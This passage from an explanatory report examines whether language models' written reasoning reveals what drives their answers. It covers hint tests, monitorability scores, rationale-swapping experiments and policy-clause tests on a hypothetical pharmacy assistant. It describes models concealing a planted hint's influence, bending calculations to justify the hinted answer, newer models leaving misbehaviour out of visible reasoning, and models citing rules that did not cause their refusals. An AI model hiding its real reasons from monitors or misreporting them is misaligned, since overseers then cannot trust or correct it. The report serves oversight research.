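Dhoot measured hint-following and reporting at four stages in the training of OLMo-3, an open model. The first checkpoint had only learnt to predict text. The second had also learnt to imitate example responses, through supervised fine-tuning. The third added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model towards the preferred response in each pair. The last added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check.

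The test put a wrong answer, as a hint, in a block of metadata above each of 100 multiple-choice questions, and sampled 20 responses per question from every checkpoint. A judge then decided whether each chain of thought concealed the hint's influence. A concealment rate of 43% is therefore a report rate of 57%.

| Checkpoint | Gave the hinted answer | Concealed the hint when giving that answer |
|---|---|---|
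| Text prediction only | About 10% | Highest of the four |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Nearly twice as often, the highest | 43%, the lowest |
| DPO | Slightly less often | Over 50% |
| Reinforcement learning | Least often | About as much as after DPO |

Between the last two checkpoints, hints influenced the model less but its tendency to report them hardly changed, so a drop in mentions would have been a fair sign that their influence had dropped. Between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, a drop in mentions would have been misleading, because the model followed hints almost as often but concealed them more.

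The rationales also changed. After supervised fine-tuning, the model often worked out the correct answer, noted that the metadata indicated a different one, and gave that answer instead. After DPO, it tended to alter constants, drop minus signs or redefine terms until the calculation produced the hinted answer. Someone comparing the rationales might conclude that the newer model had found a mathematical reason for its answer, when both versions had followed the hint.

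The first checkpoint's high concealment rate is mostly an artefact. Of the responses counted as concealing, 85% rambled, often repeating the question, 9% gave the answer before any reasoning, and 6% contained no reasoning. Some of its hint-following may also be due to chance. A model that got half of these questions wrong, with its errors spread evenly over nine wrong options, would choose the hinted one about 6% of the time even without the hint.

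When the model at the last checkpoint followed the hint, it usually cited another part of the metadata, such as a listed success rate, instead of the planted answer. A stricter or looser judge could therefore change its concealment rate a lot too. Dhoot found a similar but noisier pattern on a second set of questions. All the results come from one model family, so they show that reporting can change between training stages, but not that DPO generally makes it worse.

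### A score for monitorability

OpenAI tracks monitorability, a broader quantity than the report rate. It is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict something about a model's behaviour from what the monitor can see, such as the chain of thought. Guan and colleagues distinguish it from faithfulness. A model doing long multiplication may leave out that 2 × 2 = 4, which makes its reasoning incomplete, but a monitor that can supply the fact can still follow the reasoning. Monitoring can fail when the reasoning contains the relevant information in a form the monitor can't interpret.

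OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations of three types. Intervention evaluations resemble hint tests. Process evaluations use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. Outcome-property evaluations check whether the monitor can predict something measurable about the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

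The score, called g-mean², is

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

In a hint test, sensitivity is the share of influenced responses in which the monitor detects the influence, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced responses in which it correctly finds none. If the monitor counts every mention of the hint, and nothing else, as a sign of influence, the score (sensitivity times specificity) is r × (1 − f), where r, the report rate, is the share of influenced responses that mention the hint and f is the share of uninfluenced responses that do. A model that mentioned every possible factor in every rationale would have a perfect report rate but a score of zero, because f would also be 1.

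The pharmacy would still need r and f separately, because two versions can have the same influence and the same monitorability but very different rationales. A version with r at 50% and f at zero scores 0.5, and so does one with r at 100% and f at 50%. If the factor influences 30% of responses, the first version mentions it in 15% of all responses and the second in 65%.

OpenAI found that most of the leading reasoning models it tested were fairly monitorable, and more so when they reasoned for longer. Monitorability rose early in two of its large reinforcement-learning runs and then changed little. OpenAI now publishes monitorability scores in its system cards, which describe a model's testing, and has added them to the cards of several older models. Outsiders can therefore compare versions if the monitor and the filtering method stayed the same.

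### How training data affects reporting

Other developers had also noticed that monitorability can improve early in reinforcement learning, even though the training rewards only correct answers. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested whether this always happens. They trained two small reasoning models on different kinds of problem and measured g-mean² along the way. These are the average gains on a selection of their tests:

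| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures are probably somewhat high, since they use the best score within the first 300 steps and random variation can only raise a maximum. But the differences between kinds of data also appeared in other comparisons. Xiong and colleagues took models trained on the other subjects and gave them a further 600 steps of instruction-following problems. The larger model then peaked at 0.64 and the smaller at 0.57. Models that never had those problems peaked at 0.54 and 0.42, although they also had less training.

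The correlation between performance and monitorability was positive in some subjects and negative in others, and it differed between the models. Training the smaller model on hard mathematics problems gave an average monitorability score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for training on easy ones. Letting it write longer responses during training also lowered the score, from 0.36 to 0.29, while slightly improving its performance. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, because OpenAI varied how long a finished model reasoned, not how long its responses could be during training.

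The result about instruction-following is the most relevant to the pharmacy. The pharmacy's new model might refuse more often because its developer trained it to follow written rules more closely. The same training could also have made the model report its influences more often.

Xiong and colleagues warn that high scores may give a "false sense of monitorability". As scores rose, the models paid more attention to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, and less attention to their reasoning while answering. A model could therefore mention a hint because it reads the prompt closely, without using its written reasoning to reach the answer. To check this, the researchers changed the conclusion of the reasoning and looked at whether the answer changed to match. For the larger model, this measure mostly agreed with g-mean², but for the smaller one the agreement varied by subject.

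*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) found that training data strongly affected whether a model's reasoning matched its chess moves. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter model learnt to name the best move immediately, while another learnt to predict a line of four to six moves, counting both players' moves, and how much it would gain. Both then had reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and they ended up about equally strong. The copy trained on lines mostly kept its reasoning consistent with its moves, but the copy trained on single moves often reasoned through a position and then played a good move that had little to do with that reasoning.

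The researchers suggest that the second copy had learnt to recognise strong moves without learning to explain them. Their judge, another language model, checked only whether the reasoning agreed with the move. Disagreement is good evidence that the stated reasons didn't decide the move. But a model can write a consistent justification for a move it would have played anyway, so agreement doesn't prove that the reasons decided it.

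Behaviour can also improve while the reasons stay the same. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) used 200 road scenes to compare a driving model's checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two checkpoints' written reasoning differed and whether it fitted the scene. The planned sideways position improved most reliably where the newer checkpoint's reasoning was better, but the newer checkpoint often planned a better path where the reasoning was unchanged or worse. Someone who compared only the rationales would have missed many of the changes in driving. The evidence is limited because 200 scenes divided into several categories leave few in each, and reasoning can fit the scene without being faithful.

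Reporting can also improve if developers train for it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. It improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. The reward uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. After an update like this, many reasons that also influenced the old version could appear in the rationales for the first time.

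Developers can also reward particular kinds of reasoning by accident. In some of OpenAI's training runs, the models that scored responses could see the chain of thought, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Anthropic had similar accidents. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis. However, an effect too small for those tests to detect could still change how often a model mentions a single reason.

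### Newer models that report less

OpenAI's recent model GPT-6 Astra is a case of reporting getting worse. Its system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, says that its chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers had also noticed that Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. If Astra's rationales mention a questionable motive less often than its predecessor's, the motive may have become rarer, or Astra may be leaving it out more often.

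OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes of such declines. Its two indirect measures are how well a model solves problems without writing a chain of thought, and controllability, which is how well it can change the contents of its chain of thought when told to. Models that predict text better, and models with certain designs, are better at reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

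The finding that reinforcement learning can raise controllability differs from OpenAI's earlier report, in March 2026, that controllability was low in leading models and fell with further training. The effect may depend on the kind of training. Controllability is also an uncertain guide to monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found across 12 models that the relationship between the two depended on what the model had to control and on which monitorability test the researchers used.

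The link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning has more support. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that better prediction consistently increases what models can do without a chain of thought. A model's design may also matter. Looped models pass their internal activity through the same layers several times for each token, which lets them do more work before writing it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared monitorability at different numbers of loops. Changes in monitorability from four loops to eight did not correlate significantly with changes in the length of the reasoning, so a new version could write as much as the old one and still reveal less of its reasoning.

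The UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of models indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

### When there is less reasoning to compare

If a new version writes no reasoning before its response, r and f are both zero for its chain of thought, so the mention rate m is zero however often the factor influences the response. If the pharmacy's next version stopped writing a chain of thought, mentions of the drug interaction in its chain of thought would fall from 70% to zero, whether or not the interaction still influenced the response.

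When a response includes no reasoning text, the model may still have written some. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what providers promised in their documentation in May 2026. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models left out the reasoning by default, although users could change the setting. OpenAI reported the number of reasoning tokens alongside its summaries. A positive count with no text means that the provider withheld the reasoning, so users can use the count to tell a change in the model from a change in what the provider shows.

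Some models decide for each request whether to reason at all. Suppose the old version reasons about every question and the new one about only 30% of them, probably the harder ones. If the pharmacy compared all the chains of thought from both versions, it could mistake a difference in the questions for a change in the model's reasons. It should compare chains only for questions on which both versions reasoned, and report separately how often each version reasoned.

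If the new version still reasons but more briefly, a lower mention rate may just reflect the shorter text. OpenAI plots monitorability against reasoning length, so two models can be compared at similar lengths. The pharmacy could make a similar comparison by raising the new version's reasoning effort. But settings are part of a version, so it would first have to check that the refusal rate stays at about 80% at the higher setting. Otherwise it would be explaining the behaviour of a version that its customers never use.

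OpenAI also tried asking models a follow-up question after they had answered, such as whether they had meaningfully used the hint. The monitor then received the new chain of thought as well as the old one. This improved monitorability, especially when the model had originally reasoned little. The improvement was smaller when the monitor received only the model's reply to the follow-up question, which is all that many customers can see. OpenAI calls the results preliminary, and it tried only a few ways of asking.

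Counterfactual edits work even if neither version writes reasoning, but the pharmacy has to know which fact to edit. It found the drug interaction by reading rationales. If a new version wrote none, the pharmacy would have to get candidate facts from the old version's rationales, from pharmacists, or from a systematic search of the question's details.

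## Giving one version's rationale to the other

The pharmacy's new version refuses more often and also reasons differently, but the new reasoning might only accompany the refusals without causing them. An exchange test can show how much it contributes. Each version writes a chain of thought for the ibuprofen question, and each version then responds from both texts, keeping its own weights, prompts and policy. Suppose the refusal rates are these:

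| Version that responds | From the old version's text | From the new version's text |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 10% | 55% |
| New | 35% | 80% |

Switching to the new rationale adds 45 points for either version, and switching to the new version adds 25 points with either rationale. So the change in rationale accounts for 45 points of the 70-point rise, and the other 25 come from effects of the new version that don't depend on the rationale. For example, the new system prompt might make a refusal more likely even when the rationale favours answering.

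Swapping the model, prompt and policy showed which updates mattered, but a single update can affect the response both through the model's written reasoning and apart from it. The new policy might lead the model to write about the ban in its reasoning, and might also make it decline even when its reasoning never mentions the ban.

The pharmacy should collect about 200 chains of thought from each version and have each version respond once to every chain. Two hundred responses to a single chain would measure only that chain's effect. With 200 chains, the figures of 45 and 25 points are each uncertain by about 8 points. The pharmacy should also insert each version's own chains the same way it inserts the other version's. If the old version refused 25% of the time when given its own chains, the insertion itself would be changing the responses. The test can't use explanations written after the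 response.

### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians call this kind of calculation mediation analysis. Let Y(v, t) be the refusal rate when version v responds from a text by version t, with 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one. Then

direct effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) = 35 − 10 = 25 points

indirect effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 55 − 10 = 45 points

interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0) = 80 − 35 − 55 + 10 = 0 points

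The three always add up to the total change. The interaction is zero here, plus or minus about 12 points.

Suppose instead that the old version refused only 25% of the time when given the new text. The new text would then add 15 points to the old version's refusal rate and 45 to the new version's, so the indirect effect would be 15 points and the interaction 30. This could happen if the new text cites the policy and only the new version acts on such citations. The pharmacy should then report both the 15-point and the 45-point increase. Their average, 30 points, is the text's Shapley share, but neither version's refusal rate rises by that amount.

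*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) uses the same approach, taken from Judea Pearl, to study how a single model responds when the problem changes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies it to hint tests. When the hint was in metadata, its direct effect was usually larger than its indirect effect, the one through the chain of thought, but with another kind of hint the indirect effect was generally larger. For one reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so the written reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

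An update could also have effects in opposite directions. If the new rationale lowered refusals by 10 points while the update's other effects raised them by 80, someone comparing the rationales might expect the new version to refuse less often, even though it would refuse more often overall.

### Three checkpoints doing addition

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, ran an exchange test on three successive checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, taken after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. Each checkpoint had to add two numbers of up to six digits. Addition suits this kind of study because the experimenter knows every correct intermediate step, including each carry (the 1 that passes to the next column).

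On 77 problems, all three checkpoints were more accurate when they answered from the final checkpoint's text than from either of the others'. Given the same text, they did about equally well. Dalton also compared the first and last checkpoints on 100 shorter problems:

| Checkpoint that answers | From the first checkpoint's text | From the final checkpoint's text |
|---|---|---|
| First | 89% correct | 96% correct |
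| Final | 91% correct | 95% correct |

Accuracy rose by 6 points from the first checkpoint to the final one, each with its own text. The direct effect is 2 points, the indirect effect is 7, and the interaction is −3 (interval −8 to 1). The improvement therefore came mostly from the change in text, and there is no clear sign that the two checkpoints used a given text differently.

However, both checkpoints did better with no reasoning, at 99% and 98%. On these problems, the final checkpoint's text was better mainly because it lowered accuracy less. The accuracy of the answers also closely followed that of the texts, since the first checkpoint's reasoning had reached the right answer on 90 problems and the final one's on 97.

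On ten problems, the first checkpoint's text ended in a wrong answer that neither checkpoint gave without the text. Given that text, the first checkpoint repeated the error on all ten problems and the final checkpoint on seven. Ten problems are too few to show that the final checkpoint resists errors better, but they show that a text can change an answer for the worse.

### Finding the steps that matter

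An exchange test treats the chain of thought as a whole. Dalton measured the importance of single steps using attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. With the chain of thought fixed, Dalton blocked all later text from attending to one step and measured how much the model's token probabilities changed. A step's importance was its average effect on the answer or on the later step it affected most, whichever was larger.

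Steps that applied a carry scored higher in the two later checkpoints than in the first, while formatting and repetitions of the problem scored low in all three. But the DPO checkpoint's texts didn't improve accuracy as much as the final checkpoint's did, so a model can depend heavily on its written steps without reaching better answers. Steps also mostly influenced those close after them. In the final checkpoint, blocking a step affected the next one about 65 times as much as it affected steps eleven or more places later.

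Dalton then kept the block in place while the models wrote their own continuations. Blocking only the step that applied a carry did little more damage than blocking a random step. The preceding step often included the same carry, so Dalton blocked both. The final checkpoint's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%, compared with 78.6% when Dalton blocked a random pair of steps. Blocking both carry steps also changed other digits and sometimes stopped the model from finishing, so the missing carry may not explain the whole drop.

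The pharmacy could make a similar mistake by deleting one sentence about the drug interaction and finding no effect. If another sentence makes the same point, the pharmacy has to delete both to test that point's effect.

Dalton also looked for the carries in the models' internal activity. Using the activity at the end of the question, a simple classifier correctly predicted whether a column would receive a carry about 71% of the time in the first checkpoint and 74% in the final one. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right 57% of the time.

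Changing a carry internally was much harder. A successful change would alter one digit of the answer and leave the others alone. Pushing the activity along the classifier's direction had no detectable effect. Swapping a learned portion of the activity between two problems gave the predicted answer for 1 of 64 pairs in the first checkpoint and 8 of 64 in the final one. Copying activity directly from one problem to another never gave the predicted answer. The models may still use this information, perhaps spread across more of the network than these methods changed, but these experiments don't show how the direct effect works.

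### When other models read the same explanation

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested whether one model's chain of thought leads other models to the same answer. They used five models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Before passing a chain on, they had another model remove any sentences that stated the answer.

On 100 questions that required calculating a clinical value from a patient's notes, sharing a chain of thought raised agreement between models from 25% to 66%. When the task was to work out an instruction from examples, agreement rose only from 54% to 62%. Some of the added agreement was on wrong answers. On the clinical questions, gpt-oss-20b was right 43% of the time with its own chains but only 24% with the smallest model's. The smallest model improved from 14% to 34% with chains from QwQ-32B.

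Pal and colleagues also trained two other small models on the clinical task with reinforcement learning, and gave the five original models their chains of thought from before and after:

| Model that wrote the chains | Its own accuracy | Readers' accuracy | Readers' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11% to 18% | 30% to 29% | 11% to 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12% to 45% | 25% to 44% | 25% to 46% |

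After the DeepSeek model's training, its chains led readers to the same answer much more often, but the readers weren't correct more often. The pharmacy's new text could likewise be better at producing refusals without giving better reasons for them. People may also prefer such texts. In a survey of 15 researchers, chains from sources that produced more agreement got higher ratings for clarity, though the survey covered only four sources.

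### Predicting a model from its rationale

Another way to exchange rationales is to use one version's text to predict the other version's behaviour. Simulatability is how well a reader can predict a model's answers from its rationale. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, measured it in two stages. A judge, GPT-5-mini, saw a question about a Wikipedia passage and a model's answer, and predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. It then predicted again after reading the model's rationale for the first answer. The gain is

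Δ = accuracy with the rationale − accuracy without it

Over 1,204 pairs of questions, chains of thought raised accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, while post-hoc explanations raised it by only 3 to 4. Hong and Roth also gave the judge a different model's chain of thought. These are the gains in percentage points:

| Model to predict | With its own chain of thought | With each of the other two models' chains |
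|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0 | 19.0, 22.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4 | 16.3, 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.3 | 20.1, 21.8 |

A model's own text always helped the most, but its lead was as small as 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. Most of the gain came from information that the other models' texts also contained. One likely reason is that the judge never saw the passage, so any rationale that quoted it could help. Quoting only the sentence that most influenced the model's answer added 10 to 17 points.

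Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a similar pattern in 18 models on tasks such as predicting heart disease from a short patient profile. The judges had to predict a model's answer after one or two details of the case changed. Mayne and colleagues divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

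This ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' own explanations beat those of other models that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the model family. The advantage is small but consistent, so the explanations seem to contain some information specific to the model.

The pharmacy could ask a judge to predict whether the new version will decline other medicine questions. Suppose the judge is right 60% of the time without a rationale, 75% with one from the old version and 78% with one from the new. Of the 18 points gained with the new version's rationale, 15 come from information that the old one also supplies, and only 3 depend on having the new one. Both rationales should explain refusals, since otherwise the judge could learn more from the decision than from the reasons. This test also works when the pharmacy has only post-hoc explanations or can't insert text into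 a model's reasoning.

Explanations can be good on average even when some are seriously misleading. Mayne and colleagues found that 5% to 15% of explanations led all five of their judges to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

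### Text that a version would not have written

The old version doesn't normally reason like the new one, so its 55% refusal rate when given the new version's rationale comes from an artificial situation. If it had refused only 15% of the time, it might have rejected the rationale or failed to follow the text.

Training can make reasoning harder for other models to follow. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained copies of three small models on school mathematics, some by imitating worked solutions and others by reinforcement learning. They then tested whether copies of the same model could guess each other's answers from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the copies trained by reinforcement learning were worse at this than those trained by imitation.

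Qwen showed the opposite. It could solve about 61% of the problems before training, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that a model's language drifts when reinforcement learning has to teach it something new. Their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and learnt from one set of problems, so the effect may differ in larger models.

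Switching to a different model family may also make the results harder to interpret. *CoT-X* (2025) found that reasoning transferred best between models of the same family. Between families, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning tended to help Qwen3 models more than Qwen3's reasoning helped DeepSeek-R1 models. If the pharmacy switched families, an interaction in its exchange test could reflect how well each version processes the other's text rather than a difference in how each responds to the reasons.

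### Text that contains the answer

If the new version's chain of thought ends with "so I should decline", the old version may just carry out that decision. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this by giving models longer and longer portions of another model's reasoning, then either making them answer immediately or letting them continue reasoning first.

When readers had to answer competition mathematics problems immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came after the text stated the answer. On multiple-choice questions that relied more on knowledge, 64.4% came before the text stated it, probably because readers could use what they already knew. When readers could continue reasoning on the mathematics problems, 88% of their first correct answers came before the text stated the answer. Partial reasoning can therefore help a reader that is able to continue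 from it.

The pharmacy could remove the sentences that announce the decision and repeat the test. Suppose the old version then refuses 30% of the time when given the shortened text, 20 points above its usual rate. Then 25 of the original 45 points depended on the announced decision. Letting the old version continue reasoning would be less informative, because its response would then depend partly on reasoning it had added.

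### Whether the stated reasons are true

Even with the decision removed, a text can change a response without containing the true reasons for it. The remaining 20 points could come from the drug interaction, the mention of the policy or just a cautious tone. To narrow this down, the pharmacy could copy only the sentences about the interaction from the new texts into the old ones. If the new version's refusal rate when given the old texts rose from 35% to 60% with those sentences added, they would clearly matter.

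But the pharmacy still wouldn't know why the new version writes those sentences. Their cause might go unmentioned, as the patient's sex did in the thyroid experiments by Bürger and colleagues. For example, the new model might have learnt to decline any question that names two medicines, and to write about a drug interaction before every refusal. The sentences would then help to produce the refusal, but the exchange test wouldn't show what had prompted them.

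Accurate predictions wouldn't show that the rationale is right either. A judge who read that the assistant avoids individual medication advice might predict most of its refusals correctly even if the naming of two medicines triggers them, because many customers who want such advice name two medicines. To find out what prompts the sentences, the pharmacy has to edit the question, as it did with the hay-fever tablet, and see whether the assistant's new version still writes about an interaction.

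## When a rationale cites a changed rule

The pharmacy's new version cites the policy in 90% of its refusals, and the company did rewrite the policy in that release. Restoring the old policy while keeping the new model and prompt cuts the refusal rate from 80% to 30%, so the policy change contributes to the refusals, but the rule that the rationales cite may not be the cause. Suppose the old policy said the assistant "should avoid" individual medication advice, while the new one says it "must not" give such advice and adds a warning that the company may be liable for harm caused by advice on its website. The liability warning could be causing some of the refusals even though the rationales cite only the ban.

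How the pharmacy can check the citation depends on whether the model reads the policy each time it responds or a developer trained the model on it.

### A policy the model reads

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that label content under a policy the user supplies. The model takes the policy and a piece of content, such as a forum post, and returns a label with its reasoning. An ordinary safety classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled under the policy and is never given the policy itself, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. Changing a rule therefore requires retraining the classifier, whereas a gpt-oss-safeguard user only has to edit the policy text.

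OpenAI uses a similar internal tool on its own products. The company often launches a product under strict policies and adjusts them later, so the same content could get a different label a month after launch even though the tool's weights hadn't changed.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends asking the model to decide and then justify the decision briefly, citing the ID numbers of the rules it applied. These citations are easy to look up but may be wrong. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it received.

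One of OpenAI's tests supplied several policies at once and counted a response as correct only if every label was right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%. Under this strict standard, a model that got each of five labels right 86% of the time would score only about 47%. The test also checks only the labels, so a model could score well while citing the wrong rules. The ordinary gpt-oss model from which OpenAI made the larger one scored 32.5% on the same test, so the effect of a policy text depends on the model's weights.

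### A policy used in training

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024 for its o-series reasoning models, puts the rules into the weights. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety rules in the system prompt and collect the model's responses, with chains of thought that refer to the rules.
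3. Delete the rules from these examples and train the model on what remains.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which another model that can see the rules scores the responses.

Earlier methods used written rules only to label or score training examples, so the model never learnt the text. After deliberative alignment, a model can write "Let's check the policy" when its input contains no policy, and then reason from what it learnt of the policy in training.

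A model's memory of a rule can affect its response to one request and not another. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 model declined a question about igniting a firework material from a distance. In its chain of thought, o3 called the request "probably disallowed" and wrote a rule in quotation marks from memory. But with the same weights, o3 fully answered a more technically worded request for the same information.

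A model can also learn to reason about rules without reliably following them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small open models on policy reasoning written by other, mostly stronger models. The small models learnt the reasoning but could still show unsafe behaviour from before this training.

Many products use both routes. The pharmacy's assistant gets the pharmacy's policy from its prompt, and its model may also have learnt rules about medical advice from its developer.

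### Why a citation is weak evidence

A model may cite a rule even if it would have given the same response without it, just as a pharmacist might cite the rules when the real reason is a long queue. When a ban in the prompt plainly fits the question, it's an easy reason to give.

A model may also apply an old rule it learnt in training. Suppose the pharmacy relaxes its policy to allow general information about common medicines, but the model's developer had trained it to decline such questions. The assistant might keep refusing "under our policy", and customers would assume it meant the current policy.

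A model may also cite a new rule to explain a habit that training produced. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar case. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, advised earlier models to show their work before answering hard calculations, but newer ones learn to do so through reinforcement learning. If a newer model cited that advice as its reason for showing its work, the rule would be real and the behaviour would comply with it, but the habit would have come from the training rewards.

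Training on policy reasoning could make all these errors harder to notice, because it teaches a model to write fluently about rules whether or not they determine its response.

### Changing one clause at a time

In the clause test, the pharmacy checks a citation by removing, reversing or rewording one clause, leaving everything else unchanged, and measuring the refusal rate over many runs. For example, removing the ban might lower refusals from 80% to 74%, while removing the liability clause might lower them to 38%.

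With 200 runs of each text, the 6-point fall is uncertain by about 8 points, so the ban might have no effect here. The 42-point fall is uncertain by about 9 points. The liability clause influenced at least 84 of the 160 refusals, as estimated by the excess fraction, but no rationale mentions it. The corresponding estimate for the ban is only 12, although 144 rationales cite the ban.

Removing one clause can understate its effect if another clause leads to the same response, so the pharmacy should also test combinations. It might get these refusal rates, all with the new model and the new prompt:

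| Ban on individual advice | With liability clause | Without liability clause |
|---|---|---|
| New wording ("must not") | 80% | 38% |
| Old wording ("should avoid") | 77% | 30% |
| Removed | 74% | 15% |

Removing the ban lowers refusals by 23 points when the liability clause is absent, compared with 6 points when it is present. The ban can produce refusals, but it adds few when the liability clause is already producing most of them.

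The old policy also had a ban, so to explain the change between versions, the pharmacy should restore the ban's old wording rather than delete the ban. The stricter wording raised refusals by 3 points with the liability clause and 8 without it, and with 200 runs neither increase is distinguishable from zero. Adding the liability clause raised refusals by 47 points under the old wording and 42 under the new. The rule cited in the rationales did change, but most of the policy's effect comes from the liability clause, which the rationales don't mention.

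Reversing a clause is a stronger test than removing it. The pharmacy could replace the ban with "The assistant may give individual medication advice". If refusals stayed near 80%, the assistant would be following something else, such as another clause or a rule from training. Rewording a clause shows whether the model is responding to the rule or to its phrasing. If refusals fell when the pharmacy replaced "may be liable for" with "may have to pay for", the word "liable" would have been causing some of them.

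Any deletion also shortens the prompt and moves the text after it, which alone might affect the response. The pharmacy can check for this by deleting a clause unrelated to medicines, such as one about returning goods, and confirming that refusals stay near 80%.

The same runs can test the citations. With the ban removed, the assistant still refuses 148 times out of 200. If 60 of those refusals still claimed that the policy forbids individual advice, and no other clause implied it, the model must have recalled the rule from training or made it up. If the policy numbers its rules, the pharmacy can swap two of the numbers and check whether the citations change to match.

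The clause test works only for policy text that the model reads. Deleting a rule from the prompt doesn't remove it from the weights, so refusals could stay at 80% even if the trained rule caused every one of them. As with a whole policy, testing a trained rule means retraining the model without it. In deliberative alignment, the developer would have to remove the rule's influence from the example reasoning, the choice of which examples to keep, and the scoring during reinforcement learning.

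### Safe completions in GPT-5

OpenAI changed both a written policy and its training method for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Under its earlier policy on illicit behaviour, the model had to refuse any user request that sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing or came too close to doing so. The revised policy applies to the model's response instead, and the test is whether that response would make harmful action materially easier. The model can therefore give a broad overview of well-known car-theft methods but not a detailed procedure, and it must still refuse if the user states an intention to cause harm.

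OpenAI called the new training approach safe completions. It builds on deliberative alignment but changes the reward in reinforcement learning to

r = h × s

where h is how helpful the response is and s is how well it complies with the policy, each from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question has h = 0.9 and s = 0.1, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a safe overview has h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0.09, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the overview. The scores depend only on the user's prompt and the final response. This stage therefore gives no direct reward for citing the right rule in the chain of thought.

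Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5 on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's share of safe responses was 9 percentage points higher on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points higher on malicious ones. But the two models also differ in design, training data and general ability, so this comparison can't show that the policy or the new training caused the improvement.

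OpenAI came closer with a controlled experiment. It trained two smaller models that were meant to differ only in their safety training, one with refusals and the other with safe completions. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 87% of the first model's responses and 90% of the second's as safe. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%. This is good evidence that the training approach made responses more helpful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the policy's wording, because the approach also included new example responses and the new reward. To separate these effects, OpenAI would need to train a model on each combination of old or new policy and old or new training method.

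o3 answered the firework question with technical details, which GPT-5 declined to give, suggesting safety standards and licensed professionals instead. GPT-5's chain of thought included the phrase "Highly actionable instructions", which closely matches the revised policy's focus on highly actionable help. The revised rule may well have contributed to the change, but a model could also write those words because it had learnt from the new reward to avoid such details, or because it was simply better at recognising a dangerous request.

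### Claude's constitution

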